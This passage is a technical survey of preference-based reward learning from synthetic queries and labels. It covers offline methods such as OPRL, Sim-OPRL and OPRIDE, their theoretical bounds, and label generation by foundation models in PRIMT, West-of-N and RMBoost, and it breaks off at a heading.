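Kazantzidis and colleagues tested reward models trained from imagined comparisons under several shifts. The car could still drive the track in the opposite direction, and widening the road did little harm. On a narrower road, the model trained on plain comparisons could not keep the car on the tarmac without further tuning of the planner. A second model did better because its training gave more weight to comparisons the user had decided on safety. When both clips were safe, the preferred one had a label of 0.75 instead of 1, which works like label smoothing and favours a reward gap of only ln 3, or 1.1. With this model, the planner aimed to keep the car on the tarmac even where the narrow road barely fitted it. However, the car lost some speed, and on the ordinary track the model's return was significantly lower than that of the best model trained on plain comparisons.

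Performance stayed competitive when the colour of either the grass or the road changed, but became much worse when both did. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass. Every imagined clip had those colours because every recording did. They suggest adding artificial variations in colour, texture and lighting to the recordings before training the generator, but this would require predicting the shift. They did not test a reward model trained on real clips under the same changes, so their study does not show whether imagined clips made the reward model more robust to any of them.

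## Can synthetic queries help when only a fixed dataset exists?

In the intensive-care example, an agent cannot try treatments on patients, but doctors can compare courses of treatment. A hospital may have thousands of records of patients with sepsis, yet its doctors have time for only a limited number of comparisons.

The reward model can misjudge courses of treatment unlike those the doctors compared, and the dynamics model can also mispredict how patients respond to treatments that are rare in the records. In a sepsis simulator that Pace and colleagues use, drugs that raise blood pressure often raise blood glucose too, but only in diabetic patients. If the records contain few diabetics who received these drugs, a dynamics model may predict that their glucose will stay normal. A doctor who saw the predicted course would approve of it, and the reward model would correctly learn that such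 a course is good, but the resulting policy would still harm diabetic patients. An offline agent never records their real response, which an online agent would eventually observe.

### Choosing pairs from the records

One option is to ask only about behaviour already in the dataset, as Shin and colleagues do in Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). OPRL picks the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, much as Christiano and colleagues did with new behaviour. It retrains the ensemble after each round of answers, then uses the finished reward model to supply rewards for ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

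If a share $p$ of the models prefers the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. With seven models, a four-to-three split scores 0.245 and a six-to-one split scores 0.122. Shin and colleagues also tried choosing queries by information gain, but disagreement within an ensemble worked best.

A fixed dataset can be enough to teach a task that none of its recordings shows in full. In one experiment, the dataset showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze, and no recording contained a full circuit. When the comparisons favoured counter-clockwise movement, the trained policy went round the maze continuously, because offline reinforcement learning joined pieces of the circuit from different recordings.

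Shin and colleagues also found that, on many offline benchmarks, policies trained with every reward replaced by zero or another constant did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Such a policy's performance depends mainly on the quality of the recorded behaviour, so a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a reward model is good.

### How coverage enters the bound

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how much true return a policy trained with OPRL can lose. Let $V^{\pi^*}$ be the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\hat\pi}$ that of the learned one. Leaving out constant factors, their bound is

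$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\lesssim HR_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{d_T}{N_o}}+\alpha\kappa C_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{N_p}}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the dynamics model and the second from errors in the reward model. $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward, $N_o$ the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. $d_T$ and $d_R$ increase with the range of possible dynamics and rewards, respectively, that the learner has to consider. $\alpha$ is 1 if the pairs are chosen at random and at most 1 if the learner picks the most uncertain ones.

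The factor $\kappa$ measures how little we learn about the size of a reward gap from an answer when that answer is nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula it equals $2+e^{R_{\max}}+e^{-R_{\max}}$, which is about 5 when $R_{\max}$ is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10.

$C_T$ and $C_R$ are concentrability coefficients, which measure how well the data cover the behaviour of the best policy. For the dynamics,

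$$C_T=\sup_{\tilde T}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\lVert T-\tilde T\rVert_1\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\lVert T-\tilde T\rVert_1^2\big]}}.$$

Here $T$ is the true dynamics and $\tilde T$ is any candidate the learner might consider. The numerator is the candidate's average error on the states and actions of the best policy, and the denominator is its typical error on the recorded ones. $C_T$ is large if some candidate fits the recorded data well but is badly wrong on the states and actions the best policy would reach.

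For the reward,

$$C_R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1\sim\pi^*,\,\tau_2\sim\text{ref}}\big[u(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2\sim\text{data}}\big[u(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big]}.$$

The uncertainty $u(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that two plausible reward models assign to the same answer. The numerator averages this uncertainty over pairs with one trajectory from the best policy and one from a fixed reference distribution, and the denominator averages it over pairs from the dataset.

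Suppose each run lasts 20 steps and the best policy gives every patient a certain drug once. The only unknowns are what the drug does and how much doctors value the result. If a fraction $f$ of recorded patients received the drug once, then $C_T=\sqrt{0.05/f}$. With the records as the reference distribution, $C_R=1/(2f)$, because only pairs in which exactly one patient had the drug are uncertain. The last two columns show how much more data is needed to keep each term of the bound the same size.

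| Patients given the drug | $C_T$ | $C_R$ | Transitions needed | Random comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 5 | 1× | 1× |
| 1% | 2.2 | 50 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.1% | 7.1 | 500 | 100× | 10,000× |

Choosing pairs well removes most of the penalty on comparisons in this example. If every query compares a patient who had the drug with one who did not, the effective coefficient $\alpha C_R$ falls to about 1, even when few patients had the drug. If no recorded patient had the drug, both coefficients are infinite and no choice of recorded pairs helps.

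### How Sim-OPRL works

Pace and colleagues propose asking about simulated trajectories instead, in a method they call Sim-OPRL. Their practical version works as follows.

1. **Fit the dynamics.** Train five networks on different random samples of the recorded transitions. Their average is the prediction, and the largest difference between any two is the uncertainty $u_T$.
2. **Build a set of plausible rewards.** Train five reward models on different random samples of the comparisons collected so far.
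3. **Find candidate policies.** For each reward model $\hat R_i$, train a policy inside the learned dynamics to maximise $\hat R_i-\lambda_Tu_T$. Each result is a policy that could be the best one if its reward model is right.
4. **Simulate and choose a query.** Generate ten trajectories from each candidate policy, and pick the two trajectories from different policies whose comparison is most uncertain.
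5. **Ask and update.** Add the judge's answer to the preference buffer and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. **Train the final policy.** Maximise the average reward prediction minus penalties for both kinds of uncertainty, $\hat R-\lambda_Ru_R-\lambda_Tu_T$.

The method is optimistic about rewards when it chooses queries, because a course of treatment is worth asking about if any plausible reward model rates it best. It is pessimistic about the dynamics throughout, so it avoids simulated patients for whom the networks predict conflicting responses. Once the queries end, it is also pessimistic about rewards.

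The following invented scores show why it matters which policies produce the queries.

| Treatment | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 1 |

The models' predictions differ most for C and D. Model 1 gives a probability of 0.98 that the judge prefers C, and model 2 gives 0.02. For A and B, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Disagreement sampling would therefore query C and D, although neither model ranks either treatment first. The candidate policies in Sim-OPRL choose only A or B, so its query compares those two treatments, which are the ones the agent has to decide between.

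The bound for Sim-OPRL has the same dynamics term as the bound for OPRL, but $\alpha$ and $C_R$ disappear from the reward term, leaving

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{N_p}}.$$

They disappear because the simulated trajectories come from policies that might be optimal, so the comparisons cover the best policy in the learned dynamics by construction. In the drug example, the number of comparisons the bound requires would no longer depend on how many patients had received the drug, but the number of transitions it requires still would.

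This result assumes that the true dynamics, the true reward and the best policy are all among those the learner considers, that the total reward is bounded, and that the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It also requires $C_T$ to be finite and the learner to find the best-fitting models and best policies exactly. Five networks of each kind only approximate the sets of plausible models in the proof. The theory also does not provide usable values for $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_R$, which are hard to tune without access to the environment. Pace and colleagues set them by hand, to 0.5 and 0.1 in two small environments and to 1 for sepsis.

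### How many queries it saved

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to train a policy within 20 points of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 100. HalfCheetah and the four-room maze use recorded data from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The HalfCheetah data came from a random policy, and Shin and colleagues had identified this dataset as a hard case for reward learning. The sepsis simulator has 1,440 patient states and three treatments that can each be on or off. Its reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if not, and the dataset contained 10,000 simulated patients treated under a nearly optimal policy. The online method in the last column also uses queries about candidate policies, but it runs those policies in the real environment and adds the results to its dynamics data.

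| Task | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

OPRL with random pairs needed 32, 105, 92 and 108 comparisons on the first four tasks. Sim-OPRL beat OPRL with either random pairs or uncertainty sampling on every task, but its advantage over uncertainty sampling was only 23% to 30% on the three middle tasks.

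The star-shaped problem was designed to favour simulation. Every recorded trajectory passes through one state with a negative reward, so that reward largely cancels when the judge compares two of them, as off-road time did in the driving example. The learned dynamics can be used to join the start of one recording to the end of another, producing a path that avoids the bad state. Comparing this path with one that includes the bad state reveals the penalty immediately.

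For the sepsis task, saving more than 400 comparisons would matter a great deal if doctors had to make them. However, a simulated teacher answered every query in these experiments, so they do not show whether a clinician could reliably judge a synthetic patient trajectory. Pace and colleagues point out that synthetic trajectories could also let medical experts give preferences without seeing real patients' records, although the dynamics model would still have to learn from those records.

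Sim-OPRL and the OPRL baseline differ in more than the source of their trajectories. To save computation, the baseline picked the most uncertain of only 45 recorded pairs for each query. Sim-OPRL simulates ten trajectories from each of five policies, which gives it up to 1,000 pairs to choose from. It also concentrates on policies that might be optimal, while OPRL looks for uncertainty about the reward anywhere in the data. Isolating the effect of simulation would require an experiment that applies Sim-OPRL's criterion to recorded pairs.

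The environment and starting states did not change between training and testing in any of these tasks. The results therefore concern the number of judgements needed and do not show whether the learned rewards would transfer.

### Pessimism and the quality of the records

Sim-OPRL performed worse on the star-shaped problem when any of three parts was removed. Performance fell when the final policy ignored uncertainty about the dynamics, because it then tried to use a state that the records did not show how to reach. It also fell when the simulated trajectories ignored this uncertainty, because the judge was then asked about regions where the predictions were unreliable. Querying any two candidate policies was less efficient than querying the two whose comparison was most uncertain. These tests cover only a very small environment.

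Both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed many more comparisons when there were few recordings of the star-shaped problem. Data from a nearly optimal policy worked best, but data from an optimal one worked badly because its trajectories were almost all the same.

The HalfCheetah datasets show a similar pattern. The OPRL columns below refer to uncertainty sampling.

| Recorded behaviour | Comparisons to reach target: OPRL | Sim-OPRL | Return after 30 comparisons: OPRL | Sim-OPRL |
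|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71 | 50 | 47 | 49 |
| Medium skill | 49 | 36 | 63 | 69 |
| Medium and expert | 45 | 30 | 72 | 80 |

With a budget of 30 comparisons, simulation made almost no difference on the random data, and the 95% confidence intervals of OPRL and Sim-OPRL overlap on all three datasets. Switching from random to expert-level data improved the return far more than switching from OPRL to Sim-OPRL.

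### Exploring within the dataset

A learner can concentrate on decisions that affect the best policy without simulating anything. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train two reward models and, for each, a value function that estimates the future reward from each state. They then choose the two recorded segments that maximise

$$\big|\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

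If the two functions assign one segment values of 10 and 3 and another segment values of 4 and 9, the score is |7 − (−5)| = 12. If they assign the second segment values of 9 and 2 instead, the score is zero, because both functions predict the same gap between the segments and a comparison could not distinguish the functions.

Value functions help because a state's value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act well from then on. Suppose a patient can receive either a treatment known to be worth 5 or another worth somewhere between −1 and 1. The state's value is 5 whatever the second treatment is worth, so there is no need to query the second treatment.

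Yang and colleagues also make the final policy cautious. When training it, they count only 70% of the estimated future value, instead of the usual 99%, at the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most.

The method was tested with ten comparisons per task. It averaged 67 points on ten robotic manipulation tasks, compared with 57 for the best earlier method and 30 for OPRL. A separate test on seven tasks kept the cautious training and changed only how the learner chose queries. The average score was 58 with random pairs, 57 with the pairs that had the most reward disagreement, and 83 with the new criterion, value disagreement. Much of that gain came from two tasks, but the average over the other five still rose from 74 with reward disagreement to 85 with value disagreement.

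Some of the scores are weak evidence that the learned reward helped, for the reason Shin and colleagues gave. On a pushing task, a policy trained with zero reward everywhere scored 57.5, close to the new method's 59.1 and far above OPRL's 10.6. The learned reward clearly mattered on a sweeping task, where zero reward scored 29.0 and the new method scored 78.5.

In one further experiment, fifteen human evaluators answered the queries, each making 50 comparisons per task on five Atari games. The new method had the highest score in every game. In Breakout it scored 257, and the next best method scored 154.

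These results make it less certain that Sim-OPRL's advantage over OPRL came from simulation, because a better criterion applied to recorded segments can also save many judgements. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with Sim-OPRL, so it is unclear which would do better on the same data.

Their theory does suggest that staying within the dataset can increase error. The main theorem assumes that the learner can sample new trajectories from the policies it compares. A second theorem covers recorded pairs only, and adds an error term proportional to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the dataset does. Suppose the best policy always gives a certain drug, but only 0.1% of recorded patients reached the states that follow it. Then $C$ is 1,000. A larger dataset reduces this error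 term, but more queries do not.

Unjudged recordings can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* first uses the recordings to train a family of policies, each identified by a list of typically a few hundred numbers. It then uses the comparisons only to find the right list, so it doesn't need to fit a reward model.

### When recorded comparisons are enough

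Pace and colleagues warn that $C_R$ can be very large because preferences are over whole trajectories. Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, the recorded doctors gave the best treatment half the time at each step, and earlier choices do not affect later states. The best treatment is common in the data at every step, but a trajectory with the best treatment at all 20 steps has a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

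Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a learner does not always need to see such a run. They analyse a fixed set of $n$ comparisons between randomly paired trajectories, and a cautious algorithm that fits the reward and the values together. Apart from constants that depend on how answers relate to returns, the leading part of the loss is at most proportional to

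$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}}.$$

$C_{sa}$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy does. In the example, it is 2 rather than a million. The true reward is a sum over steps, so the learner can combine evidence about different steps from different trajectories.

Judging whole trajectories can still require more runs than rewarding each step. Ren and Xie show that a learner that receives one noisy total score per run can need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their proof covers scores, not comparisons.

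The guarantee fails when the goal is not a sum. Suppose a run succeeds only if every step is right, and the label records only success or failure. Ren and Xie prove that for some problems of this kind, the number of runs needed grows as $2^H$, even when $C_{sa}$ is at most 2. With 20 steps, their formula requires more than 260,000 labelled runs before the expected loss in success probability can fall below one eighth. Simulated queries would not solve such a problem, since nearly every simulated run would fail too. A judge who could say which of two failed runs went better would add information that the success label omits.

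The theoretical case for simulation is therefore weaker for ordinary cumulative rewards than the factor $C_R$ alone suggests. However, the algorithm in this theorem trains only on trajectories that appear in judged pairs. It does not include a way to choose those pairs, which a hospital with 10,000 records and time for 200 comparisons would need. Sim-OPRL and *OPRIDE* address this problem.

### What the dynamics data still limit

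Simulated queries can narrow the gap between the preference buffer and the full set of records. If the records contain each part of a good treatment plan but no doctor has judged the whole plan, a learned dynamics model can simulate the whole plan for a judge to evaluate. The judgement then provides training data on behaviour that was previously out of distribution for the reward model.

The gap between the recorded data and the real world remains, and it also raises the number of queries needed. Pace and colleagues derive a bound on the number of comparisons needed to reach a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The bound is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$, where $\varepsilon_T$ is the loss from errors in the dynamics. If the target is a policy within 20 points of the best, a dynamics loss of 10 points requires 4 times as many comparisons as perfect dynamics would,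 and a loss of 18 requires 100 times as many. At a loss of 20 or more, the bound gives no guarantee, however many comparisons the judge makes.

A policy can occasionally do better than $\varepsilon_T$ implies. Pace and colleagues construct a case in which one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, but the data leave the better action's effect so uncertain that a cautious learner with the true reward chooses the worse one. A learner that is also unsure of the reward rates the two equally and may pick the better one by luck. Errors in the reward and the dynamics can cancel in this way, but nobody could rely on it.

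Pessimism means that the method rarely shows the judge treatments whose effects are missing from the records, and that the final policy avoids them. ReQueST's realism weight restricts its queries in a similar way. As with reward ensembles, pessimism fails when the networks share an error. If all five wrongly predict that a diabetic patient's glucose will stay normal, the doctor's answers cannot reveal the mistake. Correcting it requires real observations of diabetic patients who received the drug.

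## Do synthetic comparisons help when no person answers them?

ReQueST and Sim-OPRL generate behaviour for a judge to assess. Other methods also generate the preference label, so a comparison can enter the preference buffer without anyone having looked at it. Such comparisons take little effort to produce, and a method can add them wherever the buffer lacks coverage. But they help only if their labels reflect what people would prefer in the new region. If nobody has judged behaviour there, the labels have to rely on another source of information about those preferences.

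The labels for synthetic comparisons can come from an assumed invariance, meaning that a small change to the behaviour should not change a person's answer. They can also come from the current reward model, which can label new pairs with its own predictions. A third possible source is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data such as text and images, which may have learned that people want doors to open and summaries to be accurate. A foundation model can add knowledge that is missing from the preference buffer, which a reward model trained from scratch on that buffer cannot do. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also has some general knowledge.

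### Cropping and confident pseudo-labels

SURF, which Park, Seo and colleagues introduced in 2022, shortens the segments in judged pairs and keeps the original answers, assuming that shortening doesn't change the preference. It also uses the current reward model to predict answers for pairs nobody has judged. If the model's confidence is high enough, SURF adds the pair to the training data and treats the prediction, called a pseudo-label, as a real answer.

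Cropping is safe when reward is spread evenly over a segment. Suppose one 50-step segment earns 10 for crossing a finish line at the last step, and another earns 0.1 at every step, or 5 in total. The judge prefers the first. Cropping the last five steps from both leaves totals of 0 and 4.5, but the cropped pair keeps the original label, which is now wrong.

Pseudo-labels can also be wrong when the reward model is confident. In the earlier driving example, a reward model trained on on-road footage has a progress weight of 1 and an off-road weight of 0, while the true off-road weight is −4. Compare a drive across a field ($p=10$, $o=3$) with a safe drive ($p=4$, $o=0$). The learned rewards differ by 6, so the model gives the field drive a 99.75% chance of being preferred, which would pass a threshold of 99%. The true returns are −2 and 4, so a person would prefer the safe drive just as strongly.

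If the pseudo-label were the predicted probability, the loss gradient would be zero and the model would not change. Rounding the label up to 1 gives a loss of $-\ln\sigma(6w_p+3w_o)$, where $\sigma$ turns a reward gap into a probability. Training lowers this loss by raising both weights. The off-road weight therefore moves from zero to a positive number, and the model rewards leaving the road even though no one has expressed a view about it.

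In the later comparisons described earlier, SURF beat *PEBBLE* on some tasks and did worse on others.

### How PRIMT generates behaviour and answers

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models both to answer queries and to construct behaviour for robot tasks. A person supplies only a short task description, such as "to open a door with a revolving joint".

Each pair of trajectories is compared by a language model, which is given the states and actions as lists of numbers, and by a vision-language model, which is given selected frames. Each model answers several times with the order of the trajectories shuffled, and the majority answer becomes its label. Its confidence is the average of two numbers, the confidence stated with the majority answers and their share of the votes. A set of weighted logical rules then combines the two labels. If the labels agree and at least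 one model is confident, the rules favour that answer. If they conflict, the rules favour the vision-language model when the two trajectories look very different, and the language model when one moves much more smoothly than the other. If neither model is confident, the pair counts as undecided.

Before training, a language model writes a plan for the task and turns it into code. Running the code from different starting positions and with different settings, such as the height of the gripper, produces 200 initial trajectories. Some complete the task and others fail, but the robot moves purposefully even in the failures. Early in training, the robot's own movements are mostly aimless, so pairing its trajectories with the initial ones gives comparisons with a clear answer.

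The second part edits trajectories during training. Once the system has a clear preference, it works as follows.

1. The language model identifies steps that made the preferred trajectory better.
2. It changes one of them to make the trajectory worse, for example by adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. It may smooth two or three steps on either side, and it leaves the rest alone.
3. A filter discards edits that change the states and actions too much.
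4. The language model compares the edited trajectory with the original, and the system keeps the pair only if the original wins.

Each original trajectory can have up to five such counterfactuals. They resemble the matched pairs that separate size from colour, because a counterfactual and its original share almost everything except the edited step. However, the method edits recorded numbers without running the changed actions through the simulator. A robot that really hesitated would probably reach different later states, so some counterfactuals may be physically inconsistent.

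An auxiliary loss tells the reward model which steps should account for the difference. Write $s_t$ for the original states, $s'_t$ for the edited ones and $E$ for the set of edited steps. The loss is

$$\sum_{t\in E}\ln\big(1+e^{\hat r(s'_t)-\hat r(s_t)}\big)+\sum_{t\notin E}\big(\hat r(s_t)-\hat r(s'_t)\big)^2.$$

The first sum pushes the edited trajectory's reward below the original's at every edited step, and the second pushes their rewards to be equal elsewhere. If exactly one step differs, the first sum equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, because the other steps cancel. The two losses differ when several steps are edited. Suppose the original scores 3 higher at one edited step and 1 lower at another. Its total is 2 higher, so the ordinary loss is 0.13. The auxiliary loss is 0.05 for the first step and 1.31 for the second, so training raises the original's relative score at the second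 step too. The terms of the second sum are zero wherever the two trajectories have identical states.

### What PRIMT's experiments support

Wang and colleagues tested the system on two locomotion and six manipulation tasks, with five runs each and up to 20,000 comparisons per run. The system learned faster and performed better at the end of training than earlier methods whose labels came from foundation models. It came close to a version of *PEBBLE* with perfect labels from the true reward, and beat it on two tasks. Generated behaviour can apparently make up for some labelling errors, but a fairer test of the labels would give that version of *PEBBLE* the same starting trajectories.

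On two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object, removing the starting trajectories slowed the agent's early learning, but it reached a similar final level. Removing the counterfactuals or the auxiliary loss substantially reduced its final performance. Performance also dropped sharply when the system simply used the label from the more confident of the two models.

The next table shows how closely learned rewards matched true rewards along the same trajectories, measured by $R^2$. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means a worse fit than predicting the average reward everywhere.

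| Task | Full system | No auxiliary loss | No counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

On two of these tasks, using counterfactuals without the auxiliary loss gave a worse match than using none. The reward model needed information about where the edits were, as well as more comparisons.

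In a preliminary test with two robot arms, the final success rate was 64%, compared with 33% for a method that used only a vision-language model's labels and 78% for perfect labels. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation succeeded in 7 of 10 lifts and 6 of 10 stacks, compared with 4 and 2 for an earlier method. These physical trials tested finished policies, not whether the reward model could train a new policy under changed conditions.

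Using foundation models cost about $80 to $124 per task on average, depending on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human answers would cost $1,000 to $2,000. But the performance they report for human feedback comes from the scripted teacher, which labels using the true reward, so the comparison assumes that people would label equally well.

### More synthetic experience with the same real queries

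A method can reduce the number of judgements it needs without generating synthetic comparisons. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Diffusion Models*, Feng, Wang and colleagues introduce PRIDE, which adds synthetic experience to *PEBBLE*. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learns from the agent's recorded transitions and produces new ones. The policy trains on both recorded and generated transitions, but the judge compares only recorded segments.

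With the same number of comparisons, PRIDE outperformed PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks. It learned to press a button and open a door faster, and performed about the same on two other manipulation tasks. On the cheetah-running task, it matched PEBBLE's final performance with a quarter of the comparisons. A simulated teacher answered the queries, and each result covers five runs.

On four-legged walking, results were best when half the data was generated and poor when 30% or all of it was. Feng and colleagues suggest that too little generated data adds no useful variety, while too much lets the policy overfit to generated transitions that differ from real ones.

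A saving in human feedback is therefore weak evidence that a reward model generalises better. In this case, the policy may have made fuller use of a reward model that was no better. If that model overrates leaving the road, generated driving can repeat the error in more examples. An experiment on synthetic comparisons needs either a baseline with as much policy data or a test of the frozen reward model with new policies.

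### How well generated answers match people's

Even labels from the true reward do not always match people's. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a perfect simulated teacher with a crowd of 2,033 people. The task was to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.

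The policies below are scored relative to one trained on the true reward, with 1 meaning equal performance. In the first round, the crowd and the program labelled the same clips. Later clips differed because the policies had diverged.

| Task | Same answer in first round | After first round: people | Program | After final round: people | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
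| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People's labels led to better policies than the program's early in training, but worse ones at the end. People's labels may have helped early on partly because people often called two clumsy clips equally good, while the program never declared a tie. Later, people were less able to guide a policy that was already close to the target behaviour. Agreement did not predict performance well. Running had the lowest agreement in the first round but the smallest difference between the resulting policies.

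The test also favoured the program, because the program's labels came from the same reward that scored the policies. In one example, the robot that people had trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times. The benchmark counts any departure from its reward as a failure, even if the people who judged the clips were satisfied.

A foundation model has no access to the true reward, so its answers can be wrong in other ways. In a recent test, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* had GPT-5.6 Luna rank real images from simulated robot tasks. Across eight ways of collecting and using its answers, success at opening a drawer ranged from 74% to 92%, compared with 86% for the oracle baseline. Success was lower at closing a door (39% to 54%, compared with 100% for the oracle) and pressing a button (7% to 45%, compared with 88%). The researchers had to try several camera positions to find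 workable tasks, and they made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. The model had particular trouble with grasping.

Because of this dependence on the scene, a labeller that works on a drawer seen from a good angle may fail out of distribution, such as when the robot or the camera is somewhere new. Wang and colleagues compared model labels with those of human experts on 200 button-pressing pairs. The vision-language model was generally more accurate when the two trajectories looked more different, and the language model was more accurate when their motion differed more. Generating pairs of trajectories that differ more is therefore a reasonable way to get more reliable answers from the same labeller.

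### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The policy generates $N$ answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human comparisons selects the best and the worst. The pair is added to the training data for a new reward model, with the best answer labelled as preferred. All the direct evidence about preferences comes from the human data, and the generated pairs extend it to answers the policy produces.

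Extreme pairs, made of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, are easier to label because a small scoring error is unlikely to reverse a large difference. If answer quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Under the same assumptions, it ranks more than 99% of pairs correctly when each pair is the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers.

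The paper's theorem is more general. If the reward model's preference probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability for every possible pair, then as $N$ grows, the chance that the extreme pair has the right label approaches at least $1-2\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that some possible pair has a practically certain answer. The bound is 90% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and falls to zero when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. In the driving example, the model gives the short cut a 73% chance of winning when the true chance is almost zero, so the error is above 0.5 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Because the theorem requires accuracy on every pair, it assumes that the reward model already generalises to the new region.

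The experiments started with half of a human dataset and generated the extra pairs from prompts in the other half, with $N=64$. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often a separate preference model preferred the reward model's top choice among 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the policy.

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
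| Human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With random generated pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best against random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best against worst answer | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs made the reward model slightly worse, while labelling extreme pairs improved it. In some cases, labelling extreme pairs helped more than doubling the human data did. Discarding the pairs with the least confident labels improved the model further, as did discarding pairs containing answers the policy was unlikely to give. The gains were larger when the starting reward model was more accurate.

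Some of the gain probably came from the labelling model judging both answers in a pair together, which is more accurate than scoring each separately but less convenient for reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the Reddit comparisons was 72.5%, the same as the new reward model's. The generated pairs may therefore have transferred its knowledge to a model that scores answers separately, without adding knowledge of what people want.

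### RMBoost

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the label before creating the pair. A language model writes an answer, and the system selects whether the second answer should be better or worse. The language model then rewrites the first answer accordingly, following instructions that list qualities such as accuracy, coverage and relevance. A person still has to write that list, and so supplies information about preferences as general criteria instead of judgements of individual pairs.

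In their analysis, this exchanges label errors for a change in the distribution of answers. For each training example, let $\beta$ be its probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in accurately labelled data, which is ideally 1. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 99% of the time, and a model's labels are wrong 10% of the time. The model then labels B as preferred in 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 10.8% of cases instead of 1%, so $\beta$ is 10.8 for the example in which B is labelled as preferred. With a deliberate rewrite, $\beta$ depends on how much more likely the second answer is under the rewriting instructions than under the ordinary prompt. But this analysis assumes that the rewrite is better or worse as intended.

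The experiments compare the method with West-of-N, RLAIF and RLCD. RLAIF uses a language model to label two sampled answers. RLCD generates one answer with an encouraging prompt and the other with a discouraging prompt. The table gives average accuracy on human or model preference labels for three of the reward models that Shen and colleagues trained.

| Training data | Question answering | General instructions | Summaries |
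|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 67.2% | 87.8% | 75.5% |
| Original and RLAIF | 63.5% | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| Original and West-of-N | 64.6% | 90.6% | 75.4% |
| Original and RLCD | 67.1% | 92.1% | 76.7% |
| Original and RMBoost | 70.4% | 92.7% | 77.6% |
| RMBoost only | 62.0% | 77.3% | 70.6% |

For these three models, adding RMBoost data raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and adding RLAIF data lowered it in all nine. RMBoost data was useful only as a supplement, since using it alone gave lower accuracy than the original comparisons every time. Most of the published accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so they may come from samples of 256 pairs. If so, individual differences of two or three points could be noise.

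West-of-N did less well here than in its own paper, lowering accuracy in six of the nine cases. A weaker starting model could explain this. Shen and colleagues describe the method as starting with a reward model distilled from a language model's labels, while Pace and colleagues mostly started with human labels.

The most informative test used a general request for a good or bad answer instead of the list of qualities. For one reward model, accuracy on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with the original comparisons alone, so the whole benefit in that case depended on the listed qualities. Shen and colleagues note that the method requires its users to know all the relevant criteria in advance. If people care about something the list omits, the rewriting instructions don't direct the model to vary it.

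### LENS

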